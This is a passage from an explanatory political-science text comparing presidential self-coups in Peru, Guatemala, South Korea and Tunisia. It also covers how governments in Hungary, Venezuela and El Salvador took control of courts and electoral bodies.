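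The prices are a less certain guide to the strength of each check than this suggests. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido accept this as part of the explanation, but point out that the channels were heavily in debt. A more serious problem is that the list begins in 1998. By then Fujimori had purged the courts and replaced Congress, and 73 percent of judges held only provisional posts. The government could dismiss these judges, so they had little to bargain with. In 1992 the government had not bought Congress, and Fujimori openly broke the constitution, with the army's support, to close it. The prices therefore show the cost of controlling weakened institutions, and probably understate the cost of buying strong ones.

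### The collapse in 2000

Fujimori won his third term in May 2000, in an election that many people thought he had rigged. On 14 September two opposition congressmen released a recording of Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition legislator, 15,000 dollars to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the recording from his office. Channel N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had never bought, showed it repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe. The larger television channels held back at first but then broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

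McMillan and Zoido do not claim that such a recording is always enough. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released tapes on which President Leonid Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate the vote. Thousands demonstrated, and Kuchma waited them out. Fujimori was already weaker. Growth had averaged only 1.2 percent a year since 1998, and the May election had brought protesters into the streets. The tape was also hard to deny, because viewers could watch Montesinos hand over the money.

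### Serrano's imitation in Guatemala

In *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes* (2022), Cameron describes Fujimori's 1992 self-coup as a template for Boris Yeltsin, who dissolved Russia's parliament in September 1993, and for Jorge Serrano of Guatemala. He thinks its greatest weakness was the illegitimacy that came with such an open breach of the constitution.

Like Fujimori, Serrano had won a run-off but lacked a majority in Congress. He tried to build one with money from his discretionary budget, but legislators found they could demand more by threatening to impeach him. On 25 May 1993 he closed Congress, suspended parts of the constitution, declared emergency rule and called new elections. The constitutional court challenged the legality of his actions, and the electoral board refused to hold the elections. The army divided, and an alliance of civic groups called the Instancia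 Nacional de Consenso pressed a discredited Congress to choose a new president. After about a week of negotiations, the country's human rights ombudsman took over as president and Serrano went into exile.

Cameron attributes the outcome in Guatemala mainly to resistance from the court, the electoral board, civic groups and part of the army. Mauceri attributes the outcome in Peru mainly to preparation, since Fujimori had spent two years winning over the high command and the business community before he acted. The two explanations are compatible, and Fujimori's 1991 changes to the rules on army commanders fit both. Foreign pressure explains less of the difference, because both presidents faced it.

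Two other differences probably mattered. Serrano needed the electoral board's cooperation at once, which gave Guatemalan officials an early chance to refuse, whereas Fujimori promised elections only after he had control. Fujimori could also plausibly present himself as an outsider attacking a corrupt Congress, while Serrano had been paying legislators for their support and went into exile with considerable illicit wealth. The evidence does not show which difference was decisive. Guatemala's army might have stayed united if the court and the electoral board had complied, or its officers might already have been too divided to support Serrano whatever the judges did.

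## Why did the self-coups in Peru in 2022 and South Korea in 2024 fail within hours?

Serrano's self-coup in Guatemala collapsed after about a week. In Peru, Congress removed Pedro Castillo about two hours after he announced its dissolution on 7 December 2022. In South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol lifted martial law about six hours after he declared it on the night of 3 December 2024. Both presidents faced an opposition-controlled legislature, as Fujimori had in 1992. Kais Saied of Tunisia also lacked a parliamentary majority when he suspended parliament in July 2021, but he stayed in power.

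### Peru, 7 December 2022

Castillo, a rural schoolteacher and union leader, narrowly beat Fujimori's daughter Keiko for the presidency in 2021. Her party and its allies soon tried to remove him. Peru's constitution lets Congress declare the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any complaint. Removal takes 87 of the 130 votes, and in March 2022 only 55 members voted for it. By December prosecutors had six criminal investigations open against him, and Congress planned to vote again on the afternoon of the 7th.

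This motion would probably have failed too. La Nación's *Autogolpe fallido en Perú*, which relies on officials who had just left the palace, reports that the opposition's pessimistic forecasts fell short of 87 votes. On the evening of 6 December, several ministers expected to defend Castillo in Congress and had rehearsed their speeches. The next morning they arrived at the palace to find cameras and lights set up for an address. One minister saw Alejandro Salas, the labour minister, telling Castillo not to go ahead, while the prime minister, Betssy Chávez, and her predecessor, Aníbal Torres, backed Castillo.

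Castillo went on television shortly before noon, according to *Peru's President Tried to Dissolve Congress. By Day's End, He Was Arrested* (Taj, 2022). His hands shook, according to *Así fue el 'suicidio político' del expresidente de Perú, Pedro Castillo* (Primicias, 2022). In the official text of his speech, *Mensaje a la Nación del Presidente de la República* (2022), he accused Congress of attacking the presidency for more than 16 months in order to take over the government. He announced that he was temporarily dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew, ruling by decree and reorganising the courts and the prosecution service. He said voters would elect a new Congress with the power to write a constitution.

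Castillo then needed someone to carry this out. According to the Peruvian journalist Ricardo Uceda, the interior minister, Willy Huerta, put Castillo on the phone with the police chief, Raúl Alfaro. Castillo told Alfaro to enter Congress, remove its members and detain the attorney general, Patricia Benavides, who was investigating Castillo. When Alfaro asked on what grounds, Castillo replied that Huerta would explain. Huerta did not call back, and Alfaro and his senior officers decided not to obey.

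Others refused in public. The economy, foreign and justice ministers resigned, as did Salas and eventually Chávez. The armed forces and the police said in a joint statement, quoted by OnCubaNews, that they would not obey any act contrary to the constitutional order. The ombudsman's office called the speech a coup, and the Constitutional Court declared that nobody owed obedience to a usurping government. AS/COA's *Primer* (2022) lists the head of the army among those who resigned in protest, but he had apparently handed in his resignation the day before.

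Peru's Congress voted on removal without waiting for its scheduled debate. Its debate record, Congreso de la República's *25.ª Sesión (Vespertina)* (2023), lists the roll call at 1:05 pm, with 110 members answering, though a Congreso de la República summary, *Temas tratados en la 25.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso* (2022), gives 12:32 as the start time. The presiding officers proposed a new resolution based on that morning's speech and invited party spokesmen to speak for three minutes each, but none did. Members voted individually, including one outside the chamber who voted through a colleague's mobile phone. The debate record gives 102 votes for removal, 6 against and 10 abstentions, while the summary gives 101 in favour.

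Castillo's own side had split. Sixteen members of Perú Libre, the party that had nominated him, took part in the vote. Eight voted for removal, three voted against and five abstained. Cutipa, another left-wing member, said that he had opposed Fujimori's self-coup of 5 April and that his principles now required him to vote for removal. Congress suspended the sitting at 1:51 pm, about two hours after Castillo began to speak.

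Castillo had meanwhile left the palace by car for the Mexican embassy. The police officers driving him received orders to take him to the Lima prefecture instead, where their superiors arrested him. Shortly after 3:49 pm the vice president, Dina Boluarte, took the oath as president. Castillo's supporters, many of them in the poor southern highlands, protested for weeks, and the security forces killed dozens of people.

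### Castillo's conviction

Castillo had a legal argument for dissolving Congress. Peru's president may do so if Congress has refused its confidence to two cabinets, and he claimed that it had effectively done this in November, when it rejected motions from Torres. The Constitutional Court ruled against this reading in May 2023. Even a president who met the condition would have no right to reorganise the courts or to have a new Congress replace the constitution.

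In November 2025 a special panel of the Supreme Court sentenced Castillo to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days for conspiracy to commit rebellion. Prosecutors had asked for 34 years for rebellion, which Peruvian law defines as rising in arms, but nobody had taken up arms for him. Because his plan failed, he was convicted of a lesser crime, but the change of charge has also put the conviction at risk. La República's *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena al expresidente Castillo* (2026) quotes unnamed court sources who expect the judges to annul the trial. Prosecutors had investigated the conspiracy charge and then dropped it from the indictment, so the panel may have had no power to convict him of it.

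The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear the appeals. Castillo wants an acquittal or a new trial, as Gestión reported in *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026). By 18 November the court had not set a date, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026).

Congress may have broken rules as well. In June 2026 the United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention called Castillo's detention arbitrary and recommended his release. According to Infobae's *Se frustra sesión de la Corte Suprema* (2026), the group found that Congress had brought the session forward without the required 26 signatures and without notifying him. A Lima court replied that the opinion did not bind Peru. Congress's speed made the removal effective, but it also gave Castillo his best complaint about it. If Congress had followed the ordinary timetable, he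 would have had more time to find an officer willing to close Congress.

### South Korea, 3 and 4 December 2024

Yoon, a former prosecutor general, won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point. In April 2024 opposition parties won 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. They cut his budget and impeached several officials, and he called them "anti-state forces".

Yoon prepared more than Castillo did. South Korean courts have found that he sent drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had floated south.

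South Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before the president declares martial law. On the evening of 3 December Yoon gathered 11 members in his office, just enough for a quorum. He called nine others too late or not at all. Several of those present later testified that he had simply told them of his decision, according to *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. At about 10:25 pm he announced emergency martial law on live television.

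Around 11 pm the army chief of staff, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, issued a proclamation banning all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and placing the media under military control. The constitution allows the president to restrict the press and public gatherings under martial law, but not the legislature. It also requires him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members, 151, demand it. The proclamation therefore banned the Assembly from holding a vote that could end martial law.

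Police closed the gates of the Assembly. Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the main opposition party, livestreamed his journey there, asked people to join him, and climbed over the fence. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, also climbed over it. Helicopters carrying special forces landed in the grounds shortly before midnight. Thousands of people had gathered outside and obstructed the soldiers and their vehicles. Some soldiers broke windows to get in. Assembly staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

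Other soldiers had entered the offices of the National Election Commission within minutes of the announcement, because Yoon suspected electoral fraud and wanted the commission's servers. Teams also set out to arrest politicians. According to a senior intelligence official, their list included Lee, Woo and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, who had condemned the declaration almost at once.

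At about 1 am, members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 of the votes coming from Yoon's party. The soldiers began to leave the building. Yoon announced at about 4:30 am that he would comply, and the cabinet then lifted the decree.

### Yoon's defence and the courts' answer

The Assembly failed to impeach Yoon on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote. It impeached him on the 14th, which suspended his powers. Investigators arrested him in January 2025, after his security service had blocked an earlier attempt. The Constitutional Court removed him from office that April.

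The first of Yoon's martial law cases to reach a final judgment concerned his treatment of the cabinet, a falsified copy of the proclamation that he later destroyed, and his use of guards to resist arrest. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence on 9 July 2026. The sentence was seven years according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, which summarises a Korea Herald report, but eight according to WFTV.

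The insurrection trial mattered more. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power in 1979 and 1980, had received a death sentence in the same courtroom in 1996, which judges later reduced.

Yoon argued that the constitution gives the president the power to declare martial law, so using it cannot be an insurrection. He said he had meant to warn the public that the opposition was paralysing the government through impeachments and budget cuts, and had no plan for authoritarian rule. In a speech a few days after the decree, he asked whether an insurrection could last only two hours.

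The judges agreed that the president has the power to declare martial law but not that it covered what he did. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, they held that martial law may not infringe on the authority of the Assembly or the essential powers of the executive and judiciary. A president who declares it for that purpose can commit insurrection even if he appears to be exercising a constitutional power. The panel treated his complaints about the opposition as a motive that did not make the aim lawful, and compared his reasoning to excusing the theft of a candle because the thief wants to read scripture by its light.

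A mistaken declaration of martial law is not always an insurrection, but the judges called sending soldiers to the Assembly the core of the case against Yoon. The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026) reports their conclusion that he meant to paralyse the Assembly and arrest leading politicians. América TeVé's *Fiscal surcoreano pide la pena de muerte para el expresidente Yoon* adds that they found he meant to govern without checks for a "considerable time". A court has to infer purpose from conduct, and Yoon disputes the inference. The proclamation is strong evidence against him, because he could have warned the public without banning the Assembly. His point about the two hours is weak, since the members who voted to end martial law were the people he had tried to stop.

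Yoon appealed, and so did the special counsel, who again asked for the death penalty. South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). The Supreme Court has already weakened one part of Yoon's defence. On 19 November 2026, in the case of his former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, it ruled that the martial law was unconstitutional and illegal, according to A News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026), though this does not settle whether Yoon intended an insurrection.

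In the same ruling, the judges voted 9 to 3 that prosecutors had not proved that Han intended to help Yoon when Han proposed a cabinet meeting. Yoon was also tried for perjury over his testimony that he had always intended to hold one. The appeals court acquitted him because he had probably tried to meet the minimum legal requirements, as The Korea Times reported in *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). So even in a sudden self-coup, Yoon wanted his actions to have a legal form, which took time and involved ministers who later testified against him.

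### Tunisia, 25 July 2021

Kais Saied, a retired law lecturer without a party, won Tunisia's presidency in 2019 with more than 70 percent of the vote. The 2014 constitution divided executive power between him and a prime minister who answered to parliament. By the summer of 2021 he had been quarrelling with the prime minister and parliament for months, the economy was in crisis, and the country had one of the highest Covid death rates in the world.

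On 25 July, a public holiday, people protested in several cities against the government and Ennahda, the Islamist party that was the largest in parliament. That evening Saied appeared on television with the heads of the armed forces and police. He announced that he was dismissing the prime minister, suspending parliament for 30 days and lifting its members' immunity from prosecution. He cited Article 80 of the constitution, which gave the president exceptional powers when the country was in imminent danger.

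Article 80 did not give Saied these powers. It required parliament to remain in session throughout the emergency, and after 30 days its speaker or 30 of its members could ask the Constitutional Court whether the emergency should continue. But Tunisia had no Constitutional Court, because the parties in parliament had never agreed on its judges, so nobody could rule authoritatively on what he had done.

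Crowds celebrated in the streets, and Saied joined them. Early on 26 July, soldiers at the gate of the parliament building turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, who also led Ennahda. He sat outside in a car for much of the day. His supporters and Saied's threw stones at each other, and Ennahda then told its supporters to go home.

Saied extended the suspension indefinitely in August and gave himself the power to rule by decree in September. On 30 March 2022 more than half of the members of parliament met online and voted to cancel his measures. He dissolved parliament the same day. In July voters approved a new constitution that he had largely written himself, with almost 95 percent in favour, though fewer than a third of the electorate took part.

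### Testing the explanations

The table compares the two quick failures with Saied's success and Fujimori's.

| | Peru 1992 | Tunisia 2021 | Peru 2022 | South Korea 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Two years spent winning over generals and business | Security chiefs at his side for the announcement | Most ministers learned of it that morning | Several commanders ready, most of the cabinet unaware |
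| Public opinion | Over 70 percent for closing Congress | 87 percent support in one poll | 44 percent for the attempt, 53 against | President's approval about 20 percent beforehand |
| Armed forces | Supported him | Supported him | Refused | Obeyed at first, without much force |
| Legislature | Shut out | Shut out | Voted after about two hours | Voted after about two and a half hours |

Castillo's lack of preparation largely explains his failure. He had not secured the support of any commander in advance, and he phoned the police chief with an order he could not justify. Yoon's failure is harder to explain, because his defence minister, several generals and the heads of the police took part, and troops were at the election commission almost as soon as he finished speaking.

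Preparation helped when it got soldiers to the legislature before its members. Yoon's mistake was to announce martial law on television before his forces were in place. He spoke on a Tuesday evening, when most members were in Seoul, and his special forces landed more than an hour later. Louis-Napoleon's police made their arrests before dawn, and Parisians read about the coup in the morning. Saied, like Yoon, announced first, but he did so on a holiday Sunday when parliament was not sitting, and soldiers reached the gate before the speaker did.

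Because the South Korean plan was kept secret, many soldiers did not know where they were going or why until they were on the way, and some officers held back once they found out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he was ordered to pull lawmakers out of the National Assembly building, and that he told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the island where it stands. Telling more officers beforehand might have made them readier to act, but it would also have given them time to refuse or warn others.

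Popularity fits the outcome in all four cases, since Saied and Fujimori had public support and Castillo and Yoon did not. But it helps a president only through what officials and soldiers expect. Peruvian officers chose within about an hour of Castillo's speech, before anyone could conduct a poll. A later poll found 44 percent in favour of his move, well above his own approval rating, because Peruvians disliked Congress even more than they disliked him. Contempt for Congress had helped Fujimori a great deal in 1992, but it did nothing for Castillo on the day, and his sympathisers began to protest in large numbers only after he was detained.

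In South Korea, ordinary people helped stop the self-coup by standing in front of the soldiers. Many of them remembered Chun's martial law of 1980, when troops killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. The soldiers had heard of it too, and few wanted to use force on unarmed civilians while cameras filmed them.

The army's choice is the most obvious cause in Peru. The day before the speech, General Manuel Gómez de la Torre, who headed the joint command, had gathered the service chiefs and told them to follow only his orders, so the military may have expected something and decided early how to respond. An earlier dissolution of Congress helps explain the officers' choice. On 30 September 2019, President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress, arguing that it had refused its confidence a second time by ignoring a motion from his prime minister and continuing to elect a judge. Congress declared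 him suspended and named his vice president in his place. The commanders went to the palace that night and recognised Vizcarra, and in January 2020 the Constitutional Court upheld the dissolution.

Vizcarra was popular, and although his legal case was debatable, he called elections under the existing rules and left the courts alone, so the commanders could support him without obviously breaking the law. They had no such legal cover when Castillo claimed power over Congress, the judges and the prosecutors in a single speech. The difference between the two presidents' claims probably explains the army's different responses better than any change within the army.

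A refusal by the army cannot explain Yoon's failure in the same way, because no South Korean command announced that it would disobey him. The soldiers went where he sent them. They still had the Assembly building half occupied when the Assembly voted, and they left after the vote.

It mattered that both legislatures could meet in person, unlike Tunisia's, but being able to meet is not enough. About 300 French deputies voted in a town hall to depose Louis-Napoleon in 1851, members of Peru's closed Congress swore in a rival president in 1992, Peru's Congress tried to replace Vizcarra in 2019, and Tunisian members voted online in 2022. None of these votes changed who governed, because the soldiers had already sided with the president. When Peru's Congress voted to remove Castillo in 2022, the army had already rejected him, and the vote gave it a new president to obey. In Seoul, the members voted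 while the soldiers were still hesitating.

South Korean law made the vote unusually clear. The Assembly needed 151 votes, which everyone from the speaker to the soldiers could count, and the opposition held enough seats to reach that number without Yoon's party. In France, the deputies had to prove that the president had committed a crime, and in Tunisia they would have had to wait for a court that did not exist.

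In South Korea, fast communication helped members reach the National Assembly. Lee's broadcast brought people to the gates while the police were still closing them, and television channels showed the vote live. The government discussed plans to cut off water and electricity to critical media outlets, and Han's conviction for his part in this survived his appeal, but nobody carried the plans out in time. In Peru, ministers resigned on Twitter within minutes, so officials who were still hesitating could see that others had already left.

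Communication seems to have determined how quickly these attempts were decided, more than which side won. Saied's self-coup succeeded in 2021 although Tunisians had smartphones, which they used to spread pictures of crowds cheering him, and Guatemala's failed in 1993 without them. Communication hastened the end for Castillo and Yoon because it spread news of people refusing to go along with them. It would have helped Yoon if the first pictures from the Assembly had shown an empty chamber.

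Four cases are too few to separate these causes properly, especially as they affected one another. Popularity made officers more willing to obey, and legal cover made it safer for them. Yoon came closer to succeeding than Castillo because Castillo would have needed a different police chief, a different joint command and most of a different cabinet, whereas Yoon needed the fence to keep out about forty more members.

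## How do incumbents take over courts and election bodies?

Yoon sent soldiers to the National Assembly because its members could outvote him. An incumbent whose party controls the legislature can use the legislature to weaken the other checks. Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Nayib Bukele in El Salvador all changed who sat on their countries' highest courts and how elections worked.

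### Why courts often come first

The usual remedy for an unconstitutional law is for judges to annul it, so a leader who plans many such laws has a reason to disable the courts early, as Scheppele points out in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). Courts also give the opposition a place to resist after it has lost the legislature. Castillo-Ortiz makes this point in *The Illiberal Abuse of Constitutional Courts in Europe* (2019), drawing on earlier work on courts under authoritarian rule.

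A friendly court is more useful to an incumbent than a powerless one, because people who would protest against a decree often accept the same decision from judges, and foreign governments are slower to punish it. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) describes how Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua used the Supreme Court to escape a term limit in 2009. The constitution barred him from standing again, and he lacked the votes in congress to amend it, so his allies went to the court. Three opposition judges in a chamber of six never received notice of the session, government supporters sat in their places, and the chamber unanimously struck the term limit out of the constitution. In Poland, the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015, also lacked the votes for a constitutional amendment. It relied on a captured Constitutional Tribunal to approve laws that the old judges would probably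 have rejected.

An incumbent who controls the courts can still lose an election. In 2012 a Senegalese court of five judges, all appointed by President Abdoulaye Wade, let him run for a third term, and he lost. Control of election bodies reduces this risk. An election commission can decide who may stand and which signatures count, and the law on districts and seats determines how many votes a party needs to stay in power.

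### The methods

Landau and Dixon distinguish court packing, which changes who the judges are, from court curbing, which reduces what they can do. The first six methods in the table are ways of packing or curbing courts, and the last three concern elections.

| Method | What it achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the court | Creates seats for allies without removing anyone | Venezuela, May 2004: from 20 judges to 32 |
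| Lowering the retirement age | Removes the most senior judges together | Hungary, January 2012: from 70 to 62 |
| Changing who nominates judges | Frees the government from needing others' consent | Ecuador, 2011: a referendum leads to a new judicial council under President Correa's control |
| Narrowing jurisdiction | Puts some laws out of the court's reach | Hungary, November 2010: most tax and budget laws |
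| Ignoring rulings | Deprives a hostile judgment of effect | Poland, March 2016: the prime minister refuses to publish one |
| Dismissing judges | Empties the court at once | El Salvador, May 2021: all five constitutional judges |
| Appointing election officials | Decides who counts and who may stand | Venezuela, December 2014: the Supreme Court fills the electoral council |
| Redrawing districts | Makes the same votes win more seats | Hungary, December 2011: 106 new districts |
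| Changing the seat formula | Gives the largest party a bonus | El Salvador, June 2023: fewer seats and a new way of sharing them out |

Governments can also use promotions to gain influence over courts. In April 1973, the day after India's Supreme Court ruled against her government, Indira Gandhi passed over three senior judges from the majority and made a dissenter chief justice. This broke the custom of appointing the most senior judge, but no rule prevented it.

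Hungary and Poland both curbed their courts before they had finished packing them. Landau and Dixon think this order makes sense, because a hostile court with fewer powers can do less harm while the government waits to fill seats. Once its own judges have a majority, the government has a reason to leave the court's remaining powers alone, since approval from a court known to be powerless is of little use.

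### Hungary, 2010 to 2022

In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democrat partner won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. The electoral law that produced this result dated from the end of communism, and they had not written it. A single two-thirds vote in Hungary's one-chamber parliament could amend the constitution. That required 258 seats, and Orbán had 263.

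In July parliament changed how it chose constitutional judges. Until then a committee with one member from each party had proposed the candidates, so the government needed some of its opponents to agree. The amendment gave parties places on the committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, which let Fidesz nominate judges on its own as well as elect them. That summer parliament also ended the terms of the National Election Commission's members early and chose new ones in time for October's local elections.

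In the autumn the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance payments. Parliament replied in November with an amendment that stopped the court from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget. The judges declined to annul the amendment, but they held that they could still review such laws on other grounds.

On 18 April 2011 Hungary's parliament passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with only the governing parties' votes. It took effect on 1 January 2012, according to Eurozine's *Towards an illiberal democracy*, which criticised it for letting the government of the day entrench its economic and social policy. The new constitution also ended the right of any citizen to challenge any law before the Constitutional Court. In the months before it took effect, parliament had enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and elected judges to the new seats for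 twelve years instead of nine.

Hungary then lowered the mandatory retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, starting in January 2012. The European Commission counted 274 judges and prosecutors who would have to leave that year. Hungarian judges are promoted by seniority, so the oldest held the leading posts. Scheppele estimates that the change opened up nearly half the presidencies of the lower courts. The head of a new National Judicial Office, elected by parliament for nine years, had the main say in filling them.

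The Constitutional Court struck down the retirement rule in July 2012, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it in November. By then the office had appointed successors. The government offered the retired judges compensation or a return to the bench, but few of them got back the influential posts they had held. In March 2013 parliament amended the constitution again and repealed the legal force of the Constitutional Court's rulings from before 2012. Landau and Dixon date Fidesz's firm control of the court to about this time, and Scheppele also says the capture took three years.

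Hungary's electoral law of December 2011 reduced parliament from 386 seats to 199 and the single-member districts from 176 to 106. The governing majority therefore had to draw a new map, and it wrote the boundaries into a law that only a two-thirds vote can change. The electoral law also abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties could unite behind one candidate.

It also changed how the remaining 93 seats, filled from national party lists, compensate for votes wasted in the districts. Under the old system, votes for losing candidates counted again towards their party's list. The new law also adds the winner's surplus, meaning the votes beyond those needed to beat the runner-up. If one candidate beats another by 20,000 votes to 12,000, the loser's party gets 12,000 extra list votes and the winner's party gets 7,999. Compensation that was meant for losing parties now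 also helps the party that wins the most districts.

| Election | Fidesz share of the list vote | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old law) | 53% | 263 of 386 | 68% |
| 2014 | 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2018 | 49% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2022 | 54% | 135 of 199 | 68% |

In 2014 Fidesz lost about eight points of its vote share but kept its two-thirds majority with 133 seats, the minimum required. Any rule change that gained it even one seat was therefore enough to preserve its power to amend the constitution. It lost that power after a by-election defeat in February 2015 and regained it in 2018.

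The new rules explain only part of the gap between votes and seats. Fidesz won 96 of the 106 districts in 2014 partly because a left-wing alliance and the far-right party Jobbik split the rest of the vote, and single-round voting favors the largest party in any country. In Britain, where independent commissions draw the districts, Labour won 63 percent of the seats in 2024 with 34 percent of the vote. International monitors of Hungary's 2014 election concluded that restrictive campaign rules, biased media coverage and a blurred line between party and state had given Fidesz an "undue advantage". By 2022 the opposition had united and the party won a majority of votes as well, so the formula for turning votes into seats mattered less than Fidesz's campaign advantages.

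Scholars who agree on these facts describe the result differently. Halmai (2018), in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, calls it a "constitutional counter-revolution", but holds that it brought back neither the single-party state nor the police state. In *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012), Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele emphasise the effect on later governments. Fidesz had freed itself from most checks, but it had also put loyalists into long-term posts from which they could block whatever its successors tried to do. The loyalists held those posts through three more elections, and Orbán lost office only in 2026.

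### Venezuela

By early 2004, lawyers in Caracas generally believed that the 20 judges of Venezuela's Supreme Court were split evenly between Chávez's allies and his opponents. Two rulings had infuriated his side. In the first, in August 2002, a narrow majority refused to open a case against four generals accused of joining the failed coup against him that April. The second concerned a referendum to remove him from office.

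Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* reports that Venezuela's opposition collected 2,708,510 signatures for a referendum on recalling President Hugo Chávez, and that the National Electoral Council rejected 876,017 of them in March 2004, which left too few. The Supreme Court's electoral chamber, where the opposition had a majority, declared the signatures valid. A week later the constitutional chamber, where Chávez had a majority, overruled it. The opposition had to ask signatories to confirm their signatures, and Chávez won the referendum in August.

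In May 2004 Venezuela's National Assembly passed a law that added twelve judges to the Supreme Court, two to each of its six chambers. The government had only a slim majority in the Assembly, but under the law a candidate who failed three times to get two thirds of the votes could win on the fourth with a simple majority. The constitution required a two-thirds vote to remove a judge, so the law let a simple majority "nullify" the judge's appointment instead. One of the grounds was a public attitude by the judge that undermined the prestige of the court. The Assembly probably broke the constitution's rules in passing the law, since it used a simple majority where laws of this kind required two thirds (Human Rights Watch, *Separation of Powers Under Assault*).

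Within weeks the three judges most responsible for the two rulings were gone. The Assembly nullified the appointment of one, Franklin Arrieche, after the court had blocked an earlier attempt to remove him. The other two resigned when they faced indefinite suspension. By December the governing coalition had filled all the vacant and new seats with allies, and the new court then dismissed hundreds of lower-court judges. Landau and Dixon cite the political scientist Javier Corrales, who counted no Supreme Court rulings against the national government between 2005 and 2014.

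The court became more active after Chávez's death, when his successor, Nicolás Maduro, lost the legislature to an opposition that won about two thirds of the Assembly in December 2015. Before the new members took their seats, the old Assembly appointed another group of loyal judges to the court. In February 2016 the court ruled that a presidential emergency decree remained in force despite the Assembly's rejection of it. The court also blocked an attempt to shorten the president's term.

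By then the court and the electoral council were protecting each other. In December 2014 the government failed to find the two-thirds majority needed to appoint members of the council, so the Supreme Court appointed them itself. In 2016 the opposition tried to hold a referendum on removing Maduro, as it had with Chávez. The council set conditions that were almost impossible to meet, then suspended the process after regional courts claimed to have found fraud in the signatures. Chávez had delayed a vote in 2004 that he could win, but Maduro probably could not have won one with the economy collapsing, and the council prevented it from taking place.

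### El Salvador

Bukele became president in 2019, and the next year the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court struck down several of his emergency measures against Covid. In February 2021 his party, New Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, exactly two thirds. At its first session, on 1 May, the new Assembly dismissed all five judges of the chamber and the attorney general. The judges ruled that their own dismissal was unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the building that night.

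On 31 August the Assembly passed a law retiring judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years, about a third of the total. Three days later the new Constitutional Chamber ruled that a president could stand for a second consecutive term if he gave up his duties six months before it began. Several articles of the constitution seemed to forbid this. The electoral tribunal accepted the ruling, and in February 2024 Bukele won about 85 percent of the vote.

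Meanwhile the Assembly had cut its size from 84 seats to 60 and adopted a formula that favours large parties. New Ideas won 54 of the 60 seats in 2024 with about 70 percent of the vote. In January 2025 the Assembly removed the rule that a constitutional amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures. It used its new power on 31 July, voting 57 to 3 to end the limits on presidential re-election, lengthen the term from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections.

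Because Bukele was so popular, the effects of these steps are easier to separate in El Salvador than in Hungary. He would almost certainly have won in 2024 under any electoral formula, but he needed the judges to get on the ballot. They cleared him to run only four months after they were appointed.

### Borrowed parts and rewritten constitutions

Scheppele's "autocratic legalism", a phrase Corrales first used for Venezuela, is close to what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, but Scheppele pays more attention to how separate laws combine.

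The leaders Scheppele studies can often defend a law by naming an established democracy with the same rule. She replies that democracies have other rules that limit the damage. Americans draw electoral districts for partisan advantage, but they do so state by state and must keep the districts nearly equal in population. Germany lets district populations vary by up to 15 percent either way, but it allocates list seats so that the whole parliament matches the national vote. A government "can steal an election" if it copies partisan districting from the United States and unequal districts from Germany but leaves out both countries' safeguards.

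Bukele's defence of the 2025 amendment fits her argument, made seven years earlier. He said that 90 percent of developed countries let their head of government stand for re-election without limit. But most of these leaders are prime ministers, whom parliament can remove at any time by a simple vote. El Salvador adopted the unlimited terms but kept a president whom legislators cannot remove this way.

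She also argues that the leaders copied one another. Correa's constituent assembly in Ecuador followed Chávez's, which was elected in 1999 under rules that gave his supporters 95 percent of the seats for 60 percent of the vote. Orbán enlarged Hungary's constitutional court a year after Turkey enlarged its own, and Egypt's President Mohamed Morsi later proposed a lower retirement age for judges, as Hungary had. The timing is consistent with copying but is weak evidence of it, since any government with a hostile court would probably think of adding seats. The method also predates these governments. Human Rights Watch's *Court Packing Law Threatens Venezuelan Democracy* (2004) compares Chávez's law to the packing of Argentina's Supreme Court under Carlos Menem in the 1990s.

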